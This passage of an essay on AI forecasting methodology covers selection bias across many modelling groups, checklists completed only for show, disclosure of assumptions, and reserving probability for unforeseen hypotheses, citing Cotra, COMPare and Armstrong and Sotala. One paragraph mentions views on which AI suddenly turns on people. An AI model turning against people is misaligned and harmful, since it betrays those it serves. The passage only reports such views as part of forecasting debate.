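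The problem is harder when the search happens across a whole community. Suppose 20 groups each build one model and fill in the list honestly. If one model gives a startling date, people will hear about that one, and its list won't include the other 19. Laboratory directors in physics face the same problem, but they have a five-sigma threshold to help guard against it, and forecasting has no equivalent. A public register could help if groups entered their models when they began work, so that abandoned ones stayed visible. A many-analyst study would help more. A funder could give a dozen teams the same data and the same definition of transformative AI and publish all twelve dates.

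People can also complete a checklist without serving its purpose. For the project *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. Only nine reported those outcomes correctly, although all five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. A forecaster could list weak alternatives, predict things that nobody doubts or invent unreasonable probabilities for her rivals. A completed checklist might then only make a weak forecast look rigorous, so the rivals should supply their own probabilities and someone else should choose some of the alternative inputs.

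Some forecasters may have no intermediate predictions to report. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes views on which the world looks fairly normal until AI suddenly turns on people, and notes that a series of debates about such views in 2021 did not lead to large bets. These forecasters could honestly report "none". That wouldn't make their view false, but it would tell readers that short-range results won't count for or against it.

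Disclosure lets other people find a forecast's mistakes, but it doesn't make the forecast right. Cotra disclosed her assumptions about algorithms from the start, and they were still badly wrong. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted Grace's correction and said she had found the error because he and Armstrong had published their data. But the correction took four years, and RAND's researchers were still repeating the original finding ten years after it.

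A list of hypotheses also cannot include one that nobody has thought of. A forecaster can only reserve some probability for it and say what she assumes it implies. Cotra assigned 10% to "none of these" and took that to mean no transformative AI this century, but an unforeseen method could instead need less computation than her anchors suggest. If half of that 10% were assigned to methods that succeed before 2100, her probability for the century would rise from 78% to 83%.
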